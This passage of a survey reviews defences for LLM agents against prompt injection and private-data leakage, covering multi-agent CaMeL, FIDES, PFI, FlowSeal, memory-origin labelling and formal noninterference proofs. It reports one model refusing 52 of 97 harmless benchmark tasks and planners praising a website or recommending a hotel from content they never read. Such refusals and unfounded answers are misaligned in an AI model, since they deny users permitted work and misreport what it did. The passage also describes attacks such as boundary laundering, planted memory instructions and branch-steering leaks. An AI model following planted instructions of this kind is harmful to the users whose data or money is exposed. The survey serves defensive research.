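To test the design, the researchers built MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools for each group of tasks among two to four agents under an orchestrator. In the office tasks, for example, separate agents handle email, the calendar and files. Undefended agents completed about 68% of tasks on both benchmarks, so dividing the tools barely affected performance.

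They ran every combination of user task and injection within each group, 949 in all, for each model and setting.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent separately | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Average attack success | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

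With separate protection, about nine attacks succeeded in 4,745 runs, all involving boundary laundering. In one, the orchestrator was supposed to send feedback on two websites, but it pasted the pages' text into its request to the Slack agent. One page contained an instruction to send a link to someone else, and the Slack agent sent it.

A rate of 0.2% is compatible with the proof that separate protection fails in general, because the proof shows only that an attacker can succeed for some request, while 0.2% is an average over a fixed set of tasks and injections. An attack can succeed here only if the user's task sends untrusted text to another agent, the instruction survives the transfer, and the receiving agent has the tool the attacker needs. Presumably, most of the 949 combinations fail at least one of these conditions.

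A real attacker chooses which combination to target rather than picking one at random. For example, if a company's assistant summarizes customer emails every morning and sends the summaries through a notification agent, an attacker can target that routine. The success rate there could be far higher than 0.2%, and CaMeL's guarantee for each agent would not limit it, because the planted text would arrive as part of a trusted instruction.

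Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's zero attack success rate without CaMeL may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark and shouldn't count as proof of immunity. In Dziemian and colleagues' public contest, some attack strategies transferred across 21 of the 41 scenarios and several model families, so attackers can often reuse what they learn. Multi-CaMeL's zero rate is more convincing than GPT-5.5's because the interpreter blocks a whole route of attack, however the injection is worded. The test result alone would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4% for each model.

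### The cost in completed tasks

The researchers also measured how many MultiAgentDojo tasks the agents completed without an attack.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent separately | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

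On average, separate protection lowered task completion by about 24 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 9. The additional drop from multi-CaMeL was smaller on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which an orchestrator and four agents answer questions about industrial equipment. After the researchers removed 29 impossible tasks, average completion was 79% without CaMeL, 58% with separate protection and 55% with multi-CaMeL.

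Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the drop in task completion as modest for the strongest models. That is fair for the drop from separate protection to multi-CaMeL, but less so for the total drop. GPT-5.5 lost more than 20 points on MultiAgentDojo, and Fable 5 lost about as much on AssetOpsBench. Fable 5's results on MultiAgentDojo are harder to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps recognizing the setting as a security test. On the other 45, its completion rate fell only from 91% to 84%, or three tasks.

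The trade-off is clearest with GPT-5.5, which lost those 20 points without any measured gain in security. As with a single CaMeL agent, the argument for the design depends on attacks that the benchmark doesn't include.

Most failures happened because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. In some AssetOpsBench runs, an agent couldn't find data for the right machine or dates, so it returned data for similar ones. The orchestrator then continued with its plan unchanged. This is a reliability problem even without an attacker, because the user may get a confident answer about the wrong machine.

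Even a completed task can have this problem. In the sample run with Dora's website, the planner praised the site's "clean design" in a message it wrote before any agent had opened the page. The paper presents this run as a success, and the attack did fail, but the user had asked for feedback based on the site. Completion rates may therefore overstate how useful the protected agents are for tasks that require judgment about what they read.

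### Limiting what a called agent may do

A developer can restrict what an agent is allowed to do with text instead of controlling what text reaches it. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that turns the user's request into a set of permissions. These specify the purpose, the kinds of data an agent may handle, the operations it may perform and where it may send the results. When an agent calls another, it can pass on some or all of its permissions but can't add any. Cancelling a task also cancels the permissions of every agent working on it.

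In the job applicant example, the notification agent might have permission only to message Julie on Slack. Its planner could still read the planted instruction and try to send the email, but the monitor would block it. The same approach would help in ServiceNow's case if the permissions were based on the task of processing one ticket rather than on everything the administrator could do.

In tests with two open models, injections led the agents to propose the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 cases, and the monitor blocked every one. In a separate study of 90 longer conversations, the monitor reduced the leakage rate from 84% to 20% while the agents completed all their tasks. These results depend on the permissions being correct at the start. The monitor doesn't infer what the user meant and can't correct permissions that are too broad.

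Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that if a monitor of this kind ignores the content and amount of data, it can't stop a leak to a destination that the task allows and an outsider can observe. Suppose an assistant may use a company's order history to answer a supplier's email. The reply has to go to the supplier, so the monitor would allow it even if the supplier had planted an instruction that made the agent include confidential order details. Multi-CaMeL would keep the instruction away from the planner, but a quarantined model drafting the reply could still follow it. Preventing that leak requires checking what the reply contains or restricting which data may influence it.

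## How can labels track untrusted influence through a summary?

To restrict which data may influence a reply or a payment, software has to track where the data came from, even after a model has rewritten it. A summary's wording doesn't reveal its origins, and a signature shows only which agent sent it, so information-flow control keeps the record outside the text. Software gives each piece of data an integrity label, works out a label for everything computed from it, and checks the labels before a sensitive action. Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper, *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, set out the mathematics.

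### The least trusted input decides

The simplest scheme has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) writes their order as T ⊑ U. Trusted data may go anywhere that untrusted data may go, but not the other way round. When a computation combines several inputs, its output takes the least trusted label among them. This operation is called the join, written ⊔:

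T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U.

The memory firewall described earlier uses the same rule when it gives a note no more authority than its least trusted source.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize a supplier's email and pay the invoice it mentions.

| Data | Where it comes from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The user | T |
| The email | An outsider | U |
| The summary | The request and the email | T ⊔ U = U |
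| An account number taken from the summary | The summary | U |
| An account number from the company's vendor records | Records that outsiders can't edit | T |

The summary might contain only a delivery date, an amount and an account number, none of them suspicious. The software still labels it untrusted because it computes the label from the inputs, not from the summary's wording. If the payment tool's policy requires a trusted recipient, the software rejects the account number from the summary and accepts the one from the vendor records. It would also reject a genuine account number from the email, since the label means only that an outsider could have influenced the value.

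Labels can also protect secrets. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes labels that list who may read a document. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. A summary's list of possible writers, by contrast, includes everyone who could edit either document, since any of them could have influenced the summary.

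### How FIDES keeps its planner trusted

FIDES, the Microsoft system introduced in that paper, labels every message, tool result and stored variable. It cannot reliably tell which parts of a prompt a model used, so it gives the model's output the join of all the labels in the prompt. This is safe but restrictive, because once an ordinary agent has read one untrusted email, every later decision it makes is labeled untrusted, and a strict policy would block all its payments for the rest of the session. Security researchers call this spread "taint", or "label creep" when labels reach data that the untrusted input never influenced.

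FIDES limits taint by hiding data from the planner, its privileged agent. When a tool returns a result, software compares each field's label with that of the planner's context. If a field would make the context less trusted, the software stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. For example, the planner might see an email's date but only a variable name in place of its body. Willison's scheme, by contrast, hides content by default.

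As in Willison's scheme, the planner can pass the variable to a tool or have an isolated model process the text. The isolated model's answer goes into a new variable, whose label is the join of the planner's label and the labels of all the variables the isolated model read. The planner can also open a variable, which taints the planner's context from then on.

When the isolated model returns a restricted type, such as a boolean, the label also records that type, so a policy can let the planner act on an answer that carries only one bit. This is a limited form of endorsement, which means deliberately treating a value as more trusted than its sources.

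The planner's decision and the arguments have separate labels, so a policy can set different requirements for each. A policy for messages could require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but allow the body to come from a web page. A policy for payments could require every argument to be trusted. Ordinary software checks these requirements before each call, much as CaMeL's interpreter checks its tags. FIDES tracks the data that goes into a value, but its guarantee is weaker than noninterference because an observer might still learn something from which tools the agent chose to call.

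### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o against the AgentDojo attack that worked best on that model. The attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent. It succeeded 21 times against FIDES with its policies off, because the planner could open a variable and continue. With the policies on, AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes, but the researchers inspected them and concluded that none were real injections.

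Two choices in the test made this zero easier to reach. First, the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any injection in the benchmark targeted it, which a developer facing unknown attackers couldn't do. In one banking task, this left the amounts of incoming and outgoing transactions trusted, although anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount.

The second concerns the payment policy, which checked whether the decision to pay was trusted but didn't check the labels on the arguments. A forged account number in a hidden variable would have passed if the planner had already decided to make a payment. FIDES can enforce the stricter rule from the supplier example, but the tests didn't use it. The results are good evidence that labels stop planted commands, but only weak evidence about whether they stop planted facts.

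The benchmark also shows how much taint costs. These are the shares of tasks completed without an attack, using OpenAI's o1 model.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 70% | 82% | 96% | 88% |
| Ordinary agent, policies on | 48% | 75% | 38% | 17% |
| FIDES, policies on | 65% | 68% | 56% | 54% |

With the policies on, the ordinary agent's average fell from 84% to 44%, because reading almost anything blocked its later actions. Hiding data brought the average back up to 61%. Travel was the exception because its policies allowed many of the necessary tools even in an untrusted context, so hiding data made the tasks harder without unblocking many actions.

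With its policies on, FIDES completed 50% of tasks on average with GPT-4o and more with o1. The researchers attribute the improvement to o1's better use of variables. Both models are now old, so a current planner might do considerably better, except on tasks that FIDES's policies forbid.

Completion rates can also overstate the performance of a system that hides data. In tests with GPT-4o, a version with no way to read hidden text still completed 47% of tasks, some of them by guessing. In one travel task, the planner recommended a highly rated hotel without having seen any of the ratings.

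### Asking the user to endorse untrusted data

When a task has to depend on untrusted text, someone or something must endorse it. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) leaves that decision to the user. Its system, PFI, also has a trusted agent that sees only names for untrusted data and an untrusted agent that reads the data itself. The untrusted agent can have a few low-risk tools, such as web search or access to a public folder.

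PFI records each value's source, including details such as the website or the file's owner. When the untrusted agent returns an answer, software attaches the sources of everything that agent read, since any of it might have contributed. This is the same cautious rule as the join, except that it keeps the sources' names as well as their untrusted status.

Software then alerts the user if an untrusted value is about to enter a privileged tool call or the final answer. In the supplier example, the alert would show the account number, the email it came from and the payment that would use it. A separate alert appears before the trusted agent follows instructions from an untrusted source, such as an installation guide. If the user agrees, the text enters the trusted agent's context unchanged. Approving the text is a much broader endorsement than letting through one bit, because it covers every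 instruction in the text, including any the user overlooked.

On a modified version of AgentDojo with GPT-4o, PFI completed 62% of tasks while resisting the attacks, compared with 12% for an ordinary agent. The ordinary agent completed 81% of tasks overall, but most of those were open to attack. PFI failed some tasks that the ordinary agent completed, about three quarters of them because its trusted agent misused the names for untrusted data or wrote poor queries. A better model could probably avoid many of those errors. PFI took 63% longer on this benchmark and used 91% more tokens.

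No attack succeeded against PFI, but Kim and colleagues counted an attack as stopped whenever the system alerted the user, whatever the user might have decided. PFI raised about 1.5 alerts per task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that asked about every tool call. They report no false alarms, but they count an alert as correct whenever untrusted data reaches a privileged action, and a genuine invoice triggers the same alert as a forged one.

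Users can reduce alerts by permanently trusting a source, such as a regular supplier, but that trust would still apply if an attacker took over the supplier's mailbox.

Software could also endorse text automatically. The FIDES paper mentions upgrading a document's label after an injection detector has cleared it, and warns that this could weaken the guarantee. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks often got past detectors, so a detector's verdict would be a poor basis for approving payments.

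### Estimating which inputs a model used

Finer tracking could make some endorsements unnecessary. The join counts everything a model read as an influence on its output, but when a model is asked to combine the user's notes with an email, the email might not affect the summary. If software could detect this, it could leave the email's label off the summary.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates which inputs influenced an output by measuring attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens as it produces new ones. It runs the recorded prompt and output through the model once and measures how strongly the output tokens attend to each input. A model can attend to an input without using it, so a classifier trained on labelled examples predicts which inputs the output reflects.

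The classifier gives each input a score, and the tool removes an input's label if the score is below a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers scored inputs that the model had used, taking one at random from each of *n* groups of related code repositories. For a target miss rate α, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where

*k* = ⌊α(*n* + 1)⌋.

With 1,000 groups and a target of 1%, the threshold is the tenth lowest score. If new cases come from the same distribution, the chance that a used input scores below the threshold is at most 10/1,001, or just under 1%.

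The main test of Sightline covered 2,103 groups of repositories and four small open models, with 4,918 input-output pairs per model. Real input values were rarely available, so a language model invented plausible ones from the surrounding code. Three other language models judged whether each output reflected the input. Sightline missed about 1% of the used inputs and removed the labels from 44% to 66% of the unused ones, depending on the model. The best competing method on each model removed 22% to 38%. When the researchers added Sightline to an agent's information-flow control, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got past the policy.

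These are strong results, but only 12% to 14% of the inputs in the test were unused. Out of 1,000 inputs, about 130 would be unused, and Sightline would correctly remove the labels from between 57 and 85 of them. If the 1% miss rate applies to individual inputs, it would also wrongly remove the labels from about 9 of the other 870, so between one in ten and one in seven of the labels it removed would have been needed. An agent with a long history might have many more irrelevant inputs, which would mean more correct removals for each wrong one.

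Sightline also missed used inputs more often when the model was confident in its output. For one model, with the overall miss rate set to 5%, it missed 10% of the inputs used for the most confident fifth of outputs. This matters for quarantined pipelines, where the handoff is often a short, confident answer such as "yes". Xu and colleagues found that setting a separate threshold for each level of confidence brought the miss rates back to the target.

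### Tracing influence after the agent has acted

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen et al., 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which estimates influence from an agent's log after a run has finished. It can help an investigator work out which email led to a payment, but it can't block the payment. It stores labels alongside anything the agent saves to memory, so it can trace a later action to text the agent read several sessions earlier.

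For each sensitive tool call, NeuroTaint compares the call's arguments with the untrusted text that could have reached it. It first checks for a unique marker that it attached to the source, like the tokens in Wang's relay, then for shared strings, then for similar meaning, including in any one part of a long document. If nothing matches, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call if neutral text had replaced the source. This last step is for cases where a web page changes which tool the agent uses but none of the page's words appear in the call.

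The researchers built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted content was supposed to influence a sensitive call. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini and took the majority result.

| Result | NeuroTaint | Baseline based on FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Influence correctly detected, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| Influence missed, out of 200 | 13 | 92 |
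| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |

NeuroTaint detected all 75 cases where it could rely on a marker, a shared string or a match with part of a document, 75 of the 85 that depended on similar meaning, and 37 of the 40 that depended on the hypothetical question. Ten of its 13 misses were cases where the agent had reworded the text, as a summarizer does.

The comparison with FIDES is less informative than it looks. FIDES is meant to block an action when untrusted data *could* have influenced it, so many of the baseline's false alarms are intended behaviour. The 92 misses are more surprising, because such a cautious rule should miss almost nothing. However, 40 of them came from four frameworks in which the baseline raised no alarms, which suggests a problem with how it was connected to those frameworks. Others occurred because the baseline lost its labels when a session ended, which is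 a real weakness for any system that doesn't store labels with the agent's memory.

NeuroTaint's error rates are also uncertain. Cai and colleagues scored each run by what the scenario was designed to do, so a run in which the model ignored the planted text could count as a miss. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, the detection rate fell to 55%, partly because the model stopped many attacks before there was any influence to detect. The false alarm count could be too low, because they normally required a similarity of 0.60 but used 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If those policies covered the harmless scenarios, the stricter setting would have suppressed false alarms. An attacker might also be able to mislead the model that answers the hypothetical question, because it reads the agent's history, including the planted text.

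Even a perfect trace of influence wouldn't show whether the agent acted correctly. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from information that merely influenced it. For example, a false note in memory can cause a payment without being a good reason for it. The paper's survey of 71 works also found little reporting of logs protected against tampering, which an investigator would need if the attacker could have edited the records.

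### What is lost when an estimate replaces the rule

Under the join rule, a trusted label means that no untrusted input went into the computation. This holds however the attacker words the text, as long as the original labels are correct and the software tracks every input. If the label comes from an estimate, it means only that untrusted influence looked unlikely, based on cases similar to those used for calibration. Sightline's 1% limit is an average over such cases, and an attacker can search for unusual ones where the miss rate is much higher.

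Xu and colleagues prove that a low attention score doesn't rule out influence. They construct a simple model that gives an input about two billionths of its attention, yet changing that input would reverse the output. Something similar could happen when an assistant checks an email for an objection before making a payment. If the email contains none, the model may barely attend to it, and the summary may not mention it. But the sender still influenced the payment by choosing not to object.

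Small error rates also add up over a long task. If untrusted influence passes through 20 model calls, and each has an independent 1% chance of losing the label, the chance of losing it somewhere is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the estimate. In an audit, a missed influence makes an incident harder to explain, and a false alarm wastes some of an investigator's time. But if a missing label allows a payment, one error can cost the user money. So it seems reasonable to use estimates for investigations, and perhaps for easily reversed actions, while keeping the strict rule for payments.

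### Labels that keep private data in

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studied the opposite direction of flow, from the user's private records to an outsider. The attacks contained no prompt injection. The outsider made requests that looked like ordinary work, and the agent disclosed private information while trying to help.

In one attack, the outsider asked the agent to complete its part of a shared document. In another, the agent had to delete the false claims from a list about someone, which revealed that the remaining claims were true. In a third, the outsider made the request in one channel and had the agent disclose the information in another. The researchers tested these attacks against a detailed prompt that told the agent to verify who was asking and obtain the data owner's consent. The attacks leaked between 44% and 76% of the sensitive items,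 compared with 2% to 3% for the attacks that the prompt was written to resist. The model applied the prompt's checks only when it recognized a request for information, and these tasks didn't look like one.

Shim and colleagues propose FlowSeal, which moves the checks outside the agent's model. Software labels each private record with its owner and the people who may receive it. A summary inherits the restrictions of every record it draws on, so sharing a summary of two records requires permission for both. Whenever the agent tries to write or send something, software checks the destination and the labels, even if the agent treats the action as only tidying a list.

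Across the tests, between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items leaked, and the agent completed 72% of harmless tasks, compared with 76% for the best prompt-based defence. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage in the attack based on deleting entries was 35% with an existing privacy checker and zero with FlowSeal. The paper contrasts FlowSeal with FIDES, which it wrongly describes as leaving enforcement to the language model. FIDES also checks its policies in ordinary software.

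FlowSeal uses a language model for one decision. When labels alone would block a message, a separate model compares the message with the protected records and decides whether it contains private information. This model never sees the outsider's conversation with the agent, which makes it harder to mislead. But the outsider can still influence the message it judges, and FlowSeal's proof of confidentiality doesn't cover the model's mistakes. Removing the model would strengthen the guarantee, but once the agent had read one protected record, it couldn't send even a harmless reply to anyone the owner hadn't approved.

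## What has been proved, and on what assumptions?

Tests such as those of FIDES and FlowSeal count the attacks that failed. A proof can cover every attack of a given kind, including attacks nobody has tried. But it guarantees only the property the theorem states, and only for systems that meet the theorem's assumptions.

### Comparing two runs

Suppose we run an assistant twice, each time asking it to pay the invoice in a supplier's email. Everything is identical except the email, which the supplier wrote in the first run and an attacker wrote in the second. Noninterference requires all data with a trusted label to be the same in both runs. The summaries may differ because they have an untrusted label. But if the recipient's account number has a trusted label, the money must go to the same account in both runs.

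The same comparison works for secrets. If we keep the email fixed and change the user's private records, whatever an outsider receives must stay the same.

In symbols, *a* ∼ₙ *b* means that *a* and *b* look identical to an observer who sees only data that may flow to the label *n*. Noninterference requires, for every label *n*, that

if *a* ∼ₙ *b*, then result(*a*) ∼ₙ result(*b*),

where *a* and *b* are the complete inputs to the two runs. The rule covers every possible pair of emails.

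### A theorem about every program in a language

FIDES has a proof for one agent loop design, and CaMeL has no comparable proof. Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. Their theorem holds for every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent is running.

Every value in the language has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. The conversation's label is the join of the labels of everything the program has sent. Once an email enters a conversation, the model's later answers, including any code it writes, are untrusted. To keep the planner's conversation trusted, a program can open a separate conversation, have the model read the email there, keep the labelled answer and discard the rest. A developer can therefore write the dual-LLM design as an ordinary program.

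The interpreter also keeps a label for the current branch. If something in an email led the program into a branch, everything the program computes there is untrusted. Branches that don't run are harder to handle. If a program adds a note to the planner's trusted conversation only when the supplier's email raises an objection, an email with no objection also influences the conversation, by leaving the note out. The interpreter therefore stops any program that tries to write to a trusted conversation from an untrusted branch.

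Stopping the program creates a smaller leak. It halts if the email contains an objection and finishes otherwise, so anyone who sees whether it finished learns something about the email. The theorem permits this, which makes it "termination-insensitive". Because models answer at random, the theorem compares probabilities. If the program fails to finish with probability *d*₁ in one run and *d*₂ in the other, the total variation distance between the results an observer can see is at most

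(*d*₁ + *d*₂) / 2.

For example, if the failure probabilities are 2% and 6%, the distance is at most 0.04. If both runs always finish, the distance is zero. But small leaks add up if other software keeps restarting the program. CaMeL's retry loop runs outside its interpreter, and Garby and colleagues point out that repeated attempts could reveal a whole secret one bit at a time.

A second theorem covers endorsing a value, which gives up some of a program's protection against untrusted influence but leaves its guarantee for secrets intact. No choice of emails or endorsements can make the program reveal a secret, except through whether it finishes.

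Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, has verified both theorems. They apply to the interpreter that actually calls the model, so there is no separate implementation that could differ from the one proved. However, the language treats tools and data sources as part of the program. A real bank or mailbox is outside the proof, and the developer has to label its data correctly and put the right checks on sensitive tools.

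Garby and colleagues also built an agent in the language and evaluated it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The agent tests its plan on simulated data first, so real untrusted content never influences a retry. With GPT-5.2 and no attack, it completed 75% of tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. The two aren't directly comparable, because the agent enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and its planner can endorse data. Removing endorsement cut completion from 75% to 63% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another.

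Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, the attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the plan had explicitly endorsed those contents as trusted. Because of that endorsement, the successes don't contradict the theorem, but they show how much security depends on what a planner endorses.

### Security relative to an agent that never obeys

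Noninterference can forbid things the user wants. Suppose an assistant replies to anyone's meeting request with the times the user is free. If we run it twice with different calendars, the replies differ, so the assistant violates noninterference even though it is doing what the user asked. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) considers the property too strong for this reason. A developer could instead write a policy listing what the assistant may disclose, but would need a new policy for each task.

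Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent. Both run the same plan under the same monitor, software that allows or denies every tool call and every read of untrusted content. The only difference is that the reference agent's model never follows instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is "relatively secure" if, whenever an injection lets an attacker tell two versions of the user's data apart, the attacker could also tell them apart by sending some email to the reference agent.

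If an injection makes the assistant send the user's calendar, that doesn't count as a leak, because the attacker could have got the calendar with a genuine meeting request. Sending a password reset code does count, because no email would make the reference agent send one.

The definition can be too lenient. For example, suppose a reference agent tells an outsider whether a guessed PIN is correct. The outsider can tell any two PINs apart by guessing one of them. An injection that reveals the whole PIN would therefore count as relatively secure, although an ordinary email reveals only whether one guess was right. Dongol also defines a stricter version, which rejects this leak because the reference agent's email must be chosen without knowing the secret.

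### The fence theorem

A fence takes tools away from an agent when it first reads untrusted content. Dongol proves that if the monitor revokes every tool an injection could call at that moment, and never gives those tools back, every plan is relatively secure. The result also satisfies the stricter definition. It needs these conditions:

- **Each injection causes one tool call.** A more elaborate injection might instead change a stored value that the plan later sends.
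- **The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance.** The theorem doesn't cover a model that decides whether to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's response.
- **The attacker sees only the contents and order of messages.** Refused requests must be invisible, and the theorem ignores timing. It also compares only runs in which the same number of messages reach the attacker between reads.
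- **The surrounding software works as intended.** A trusted interpreter runs the plan, every request goes through the monitor, and outsiders can't write to sources the plan treats as trusted.

For an agent that runs indefinitely, the model also mustn't go on obeying injections forever without returning to the plan.

The fence must be in place before the first untrusted read takes effect. If the plan reads an email and only then locks the sending tool, an injection can use the tool in between. But if an injection could call the email tool, the fence must remove that tool, so an assistant can't reply to the email it has just read. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent loses the same tool. A monitor that blocked every request would also satisfy relative security, so a proof of this kind needs to be accompanied by a measure of completed tasks.

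User approval can replace a fence, but approving one use of the email tool isn't enough, because an injected call may use up the approval to send private data. Approving the exact message prevents this, as long as the model eventually stops obeying injections. The attacker may still learn something from the timing, because an injected call that happens to match the approved message would send it slightly early.

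### What the proofs say about dual-LLM agents

Dongol used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove or disprove relative security for 25 small agents. Three of these agents follow the dual-LLM design. In the first, the plan reads the user's private notes and an attacker's email, has the quarantined agent draft a reply from both, and sends the draft to the attacker. Without an injection, the reply depends only on the email. With one, the quarantined agent can copy the notes into its reply, which the plan then sends. The notes leak even though the design has protected control flow, since the attacker hasn't added a tool call.

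The next agent adds tags like CaMeL's. An answer gets a private tag if any of its inputs was private, and the monitor refuses to send private values to the attacker. This agent is secure however the quarantined agent behaves, but only because it never sends a reply. Even an honest draft gets a private tag, because the quarantined agent had the notes when it wrote the draft. A developer could avoid this by withholding the notes from the quarantined agent when the reply doesn't need them. The contents of refused messages must also stay hidden, because an attacker who sees them can still learn about the notes. Seeing only the name of the refused tool is harmless.

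In the third agent, the plan branches on the tagged answer and sends the attacker a 1 in one branch and a 0 in the other. Both numbers come from the plan and have public tags, so the monitor lets them through. An injection can use this branch steering to extract information about the notes by making the answer depend on them.

Dongol's model represents CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL also has a strict mode, which tags values with the conditions that led to them and is meant to prevent this leak, but Dongol leaves it for future work. The LLMbda calculus would give each number the label of its branch, so a check on the sending tool would block it.

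These results concern only leaks, so an injection that makes the agent delete files or pay an attacker without revealing private data doesn't violate relative security. Dongol also excludes multi-agent systems, tools whose replies depend on the query (such as search engines), and agents that choose each step after reading the previous result, as many current agents do.

Adding or removing a tool can also break relative security. One example agent is secure if it can only read email or only fetch web pages, but it leaks if it can do both. Removing a tool can make a secure agent insecure if the plan uses that tool to disclose a secret deliberately. Without the tool, the reference agent no longer reveals the secret, so the same disclosure through an injection counts as a leak. A developer therefore has to analyse the whole set of tools together. Similarly, protecting each CaMeL agent separately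 doesn't protect a group of them.

### Why memory needs a fixed origin

The fence theorem can fail when an agent has long-term memory. Dongol models a reported attack in which a web page caused ChatGPT to store an instruction that later exposed the user's messages. In the model, the fence restores the agent's tools at the start of each session and then loads the memory as trusted, including the attacker's instruction. Treating the memory as untrusted restores the guarantee.

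Louck asks which evidence about a stored item a defence can safely use. Let *D*(*x*) be the authority that a defence gives to item *x*. The defence is "malleable" if an attacker can apply some transformation τ, without consent from a trusted source, so that

*D*(τ(*x*)) > *D*(*x*).

The agent might summarize the item in its own words, a trusted tool might repeat it, or the attacker might plant several items that appear to confirm one another.

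Louck's first theorem is that a defence is unsound if it evaluates items by their content or by a derivation history that transformations such as paraphrasing can break. The counterexample is an agent that acts on its own paraphrase of untrusted text. The second theorem is that security fails if the software doesn't fix each item's origin when the item is written. The third is that fixing the origin is enough for security when combined with Louck's rule, described earlier, that untrusted values need independent confirmation or the user's approval.

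The first theorem doesn't rule out every use of derivation history. Louck counts a system as a version of the sound defence if it always passes a source's label on to its summary, as the join rule requires. The second theorem shows that this model becomes insecure without labels at write time, not that every conceivable design needs them. Still, it is consistent with Fei and colleagues' proof that text alone can't reliably distinguish careful forgeries from genuine records.

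Louck checked these results by computer on a model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two confirming sources. The sound defence held in all 3,270 reachable states. Louck then checked that every possible step from a state meeting certain conditions preserves security, and argued by hand that the number of slots and sessions makes no difference. That argument looks reasonable, but the general case hasn't been verified by computer.

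Louck also tested the theory on eight models. "Laundered" attacks in the table use the three transformations above.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging content | 0% | 68% |
| Derivation history | 0% | 47% |
| Information-flow baseline | 84% | 68% |
| Origin fixed at write time | 0% | 0% |

The information-flow baseline did no better than having no defence. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *PerMIT* that the baseline treated retrieved memory as trusted, so its failures don't show that every deployment of CaMeL, FIDES or similar systems would fail. This objection is correct, and Louck's description of the baseline confirms the assumption. The test shows what happens when a system loses its labels between sessions, but it provides little evidence about systems that store labels with the memory.

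### What the user sees at the gate

Jiang and colleagues also prove two theorems about their own memory system. Its planner receives only references to untrusted content and to summaries of it until a person or a verifying model approves the exact text. The first theorem is that every value reaching a sensitive tool is one the user typed or one the user approved for that tool.

The second also compares two runs, in which the user's messages are the same but the untrusted content may differ. If the gate displays the same information and receives the same decisions in both runs, the planner must behave identically. Untrusted content can therefore influence the planner only through what the gate displays and the decisions made there. This guarantee is weaker than noninterference, but it allows the agent to use outside information. Louck's theorem covers important actions but not misleading answers.

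Neither theorem guarantees that the approvals are wise. The first assumes that the user intends each value they approve, and a verifying model could be fooled. An approval also remains valid for later uses of the same tool. If the user approves a supplier's account for one payment, the agent may use that account for another payment without asking again, perhaps for a different amount. Lean has checked both theorems for the system's single-user core, but it has not checked them for the shared memory or verified that a deployed product matches that core.

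### Checking a plan before it runs

Software can check some rules in advance because they don't depend on what the untrusted content turns out to be. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds this step to CaMeL. Its software turns a plan into a finite set of states, one for each point in the program, with links to every possible next step. A program called a model checker then searches all the paths through these states for one that breaks a rule.

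In the earlier CaMeL plan for answering a supplier, the quarantined agent extracts the reply address from the email. The checker treats anything from the quarantined agent as tainted. A rule against tainted recipients could look like this:

AG(send_email ⇒ recipient_trusted),

where AG means "at every point on every path". The plan breaks the rule, so the checker reports the offending path and the planner tries to repair it. All this happens before the assistant opens the email. The verdict therefore can't reveal anything about the email, unlike a program that stops halfway through.

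Rules can also cover the whole plan, such as requiring the agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network, or to eventually close any incident ticket it opens. CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time and can't naturally express such requirements. In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans, the checker caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows that the checker supports a wider range of rules, but not which system is safer overall.

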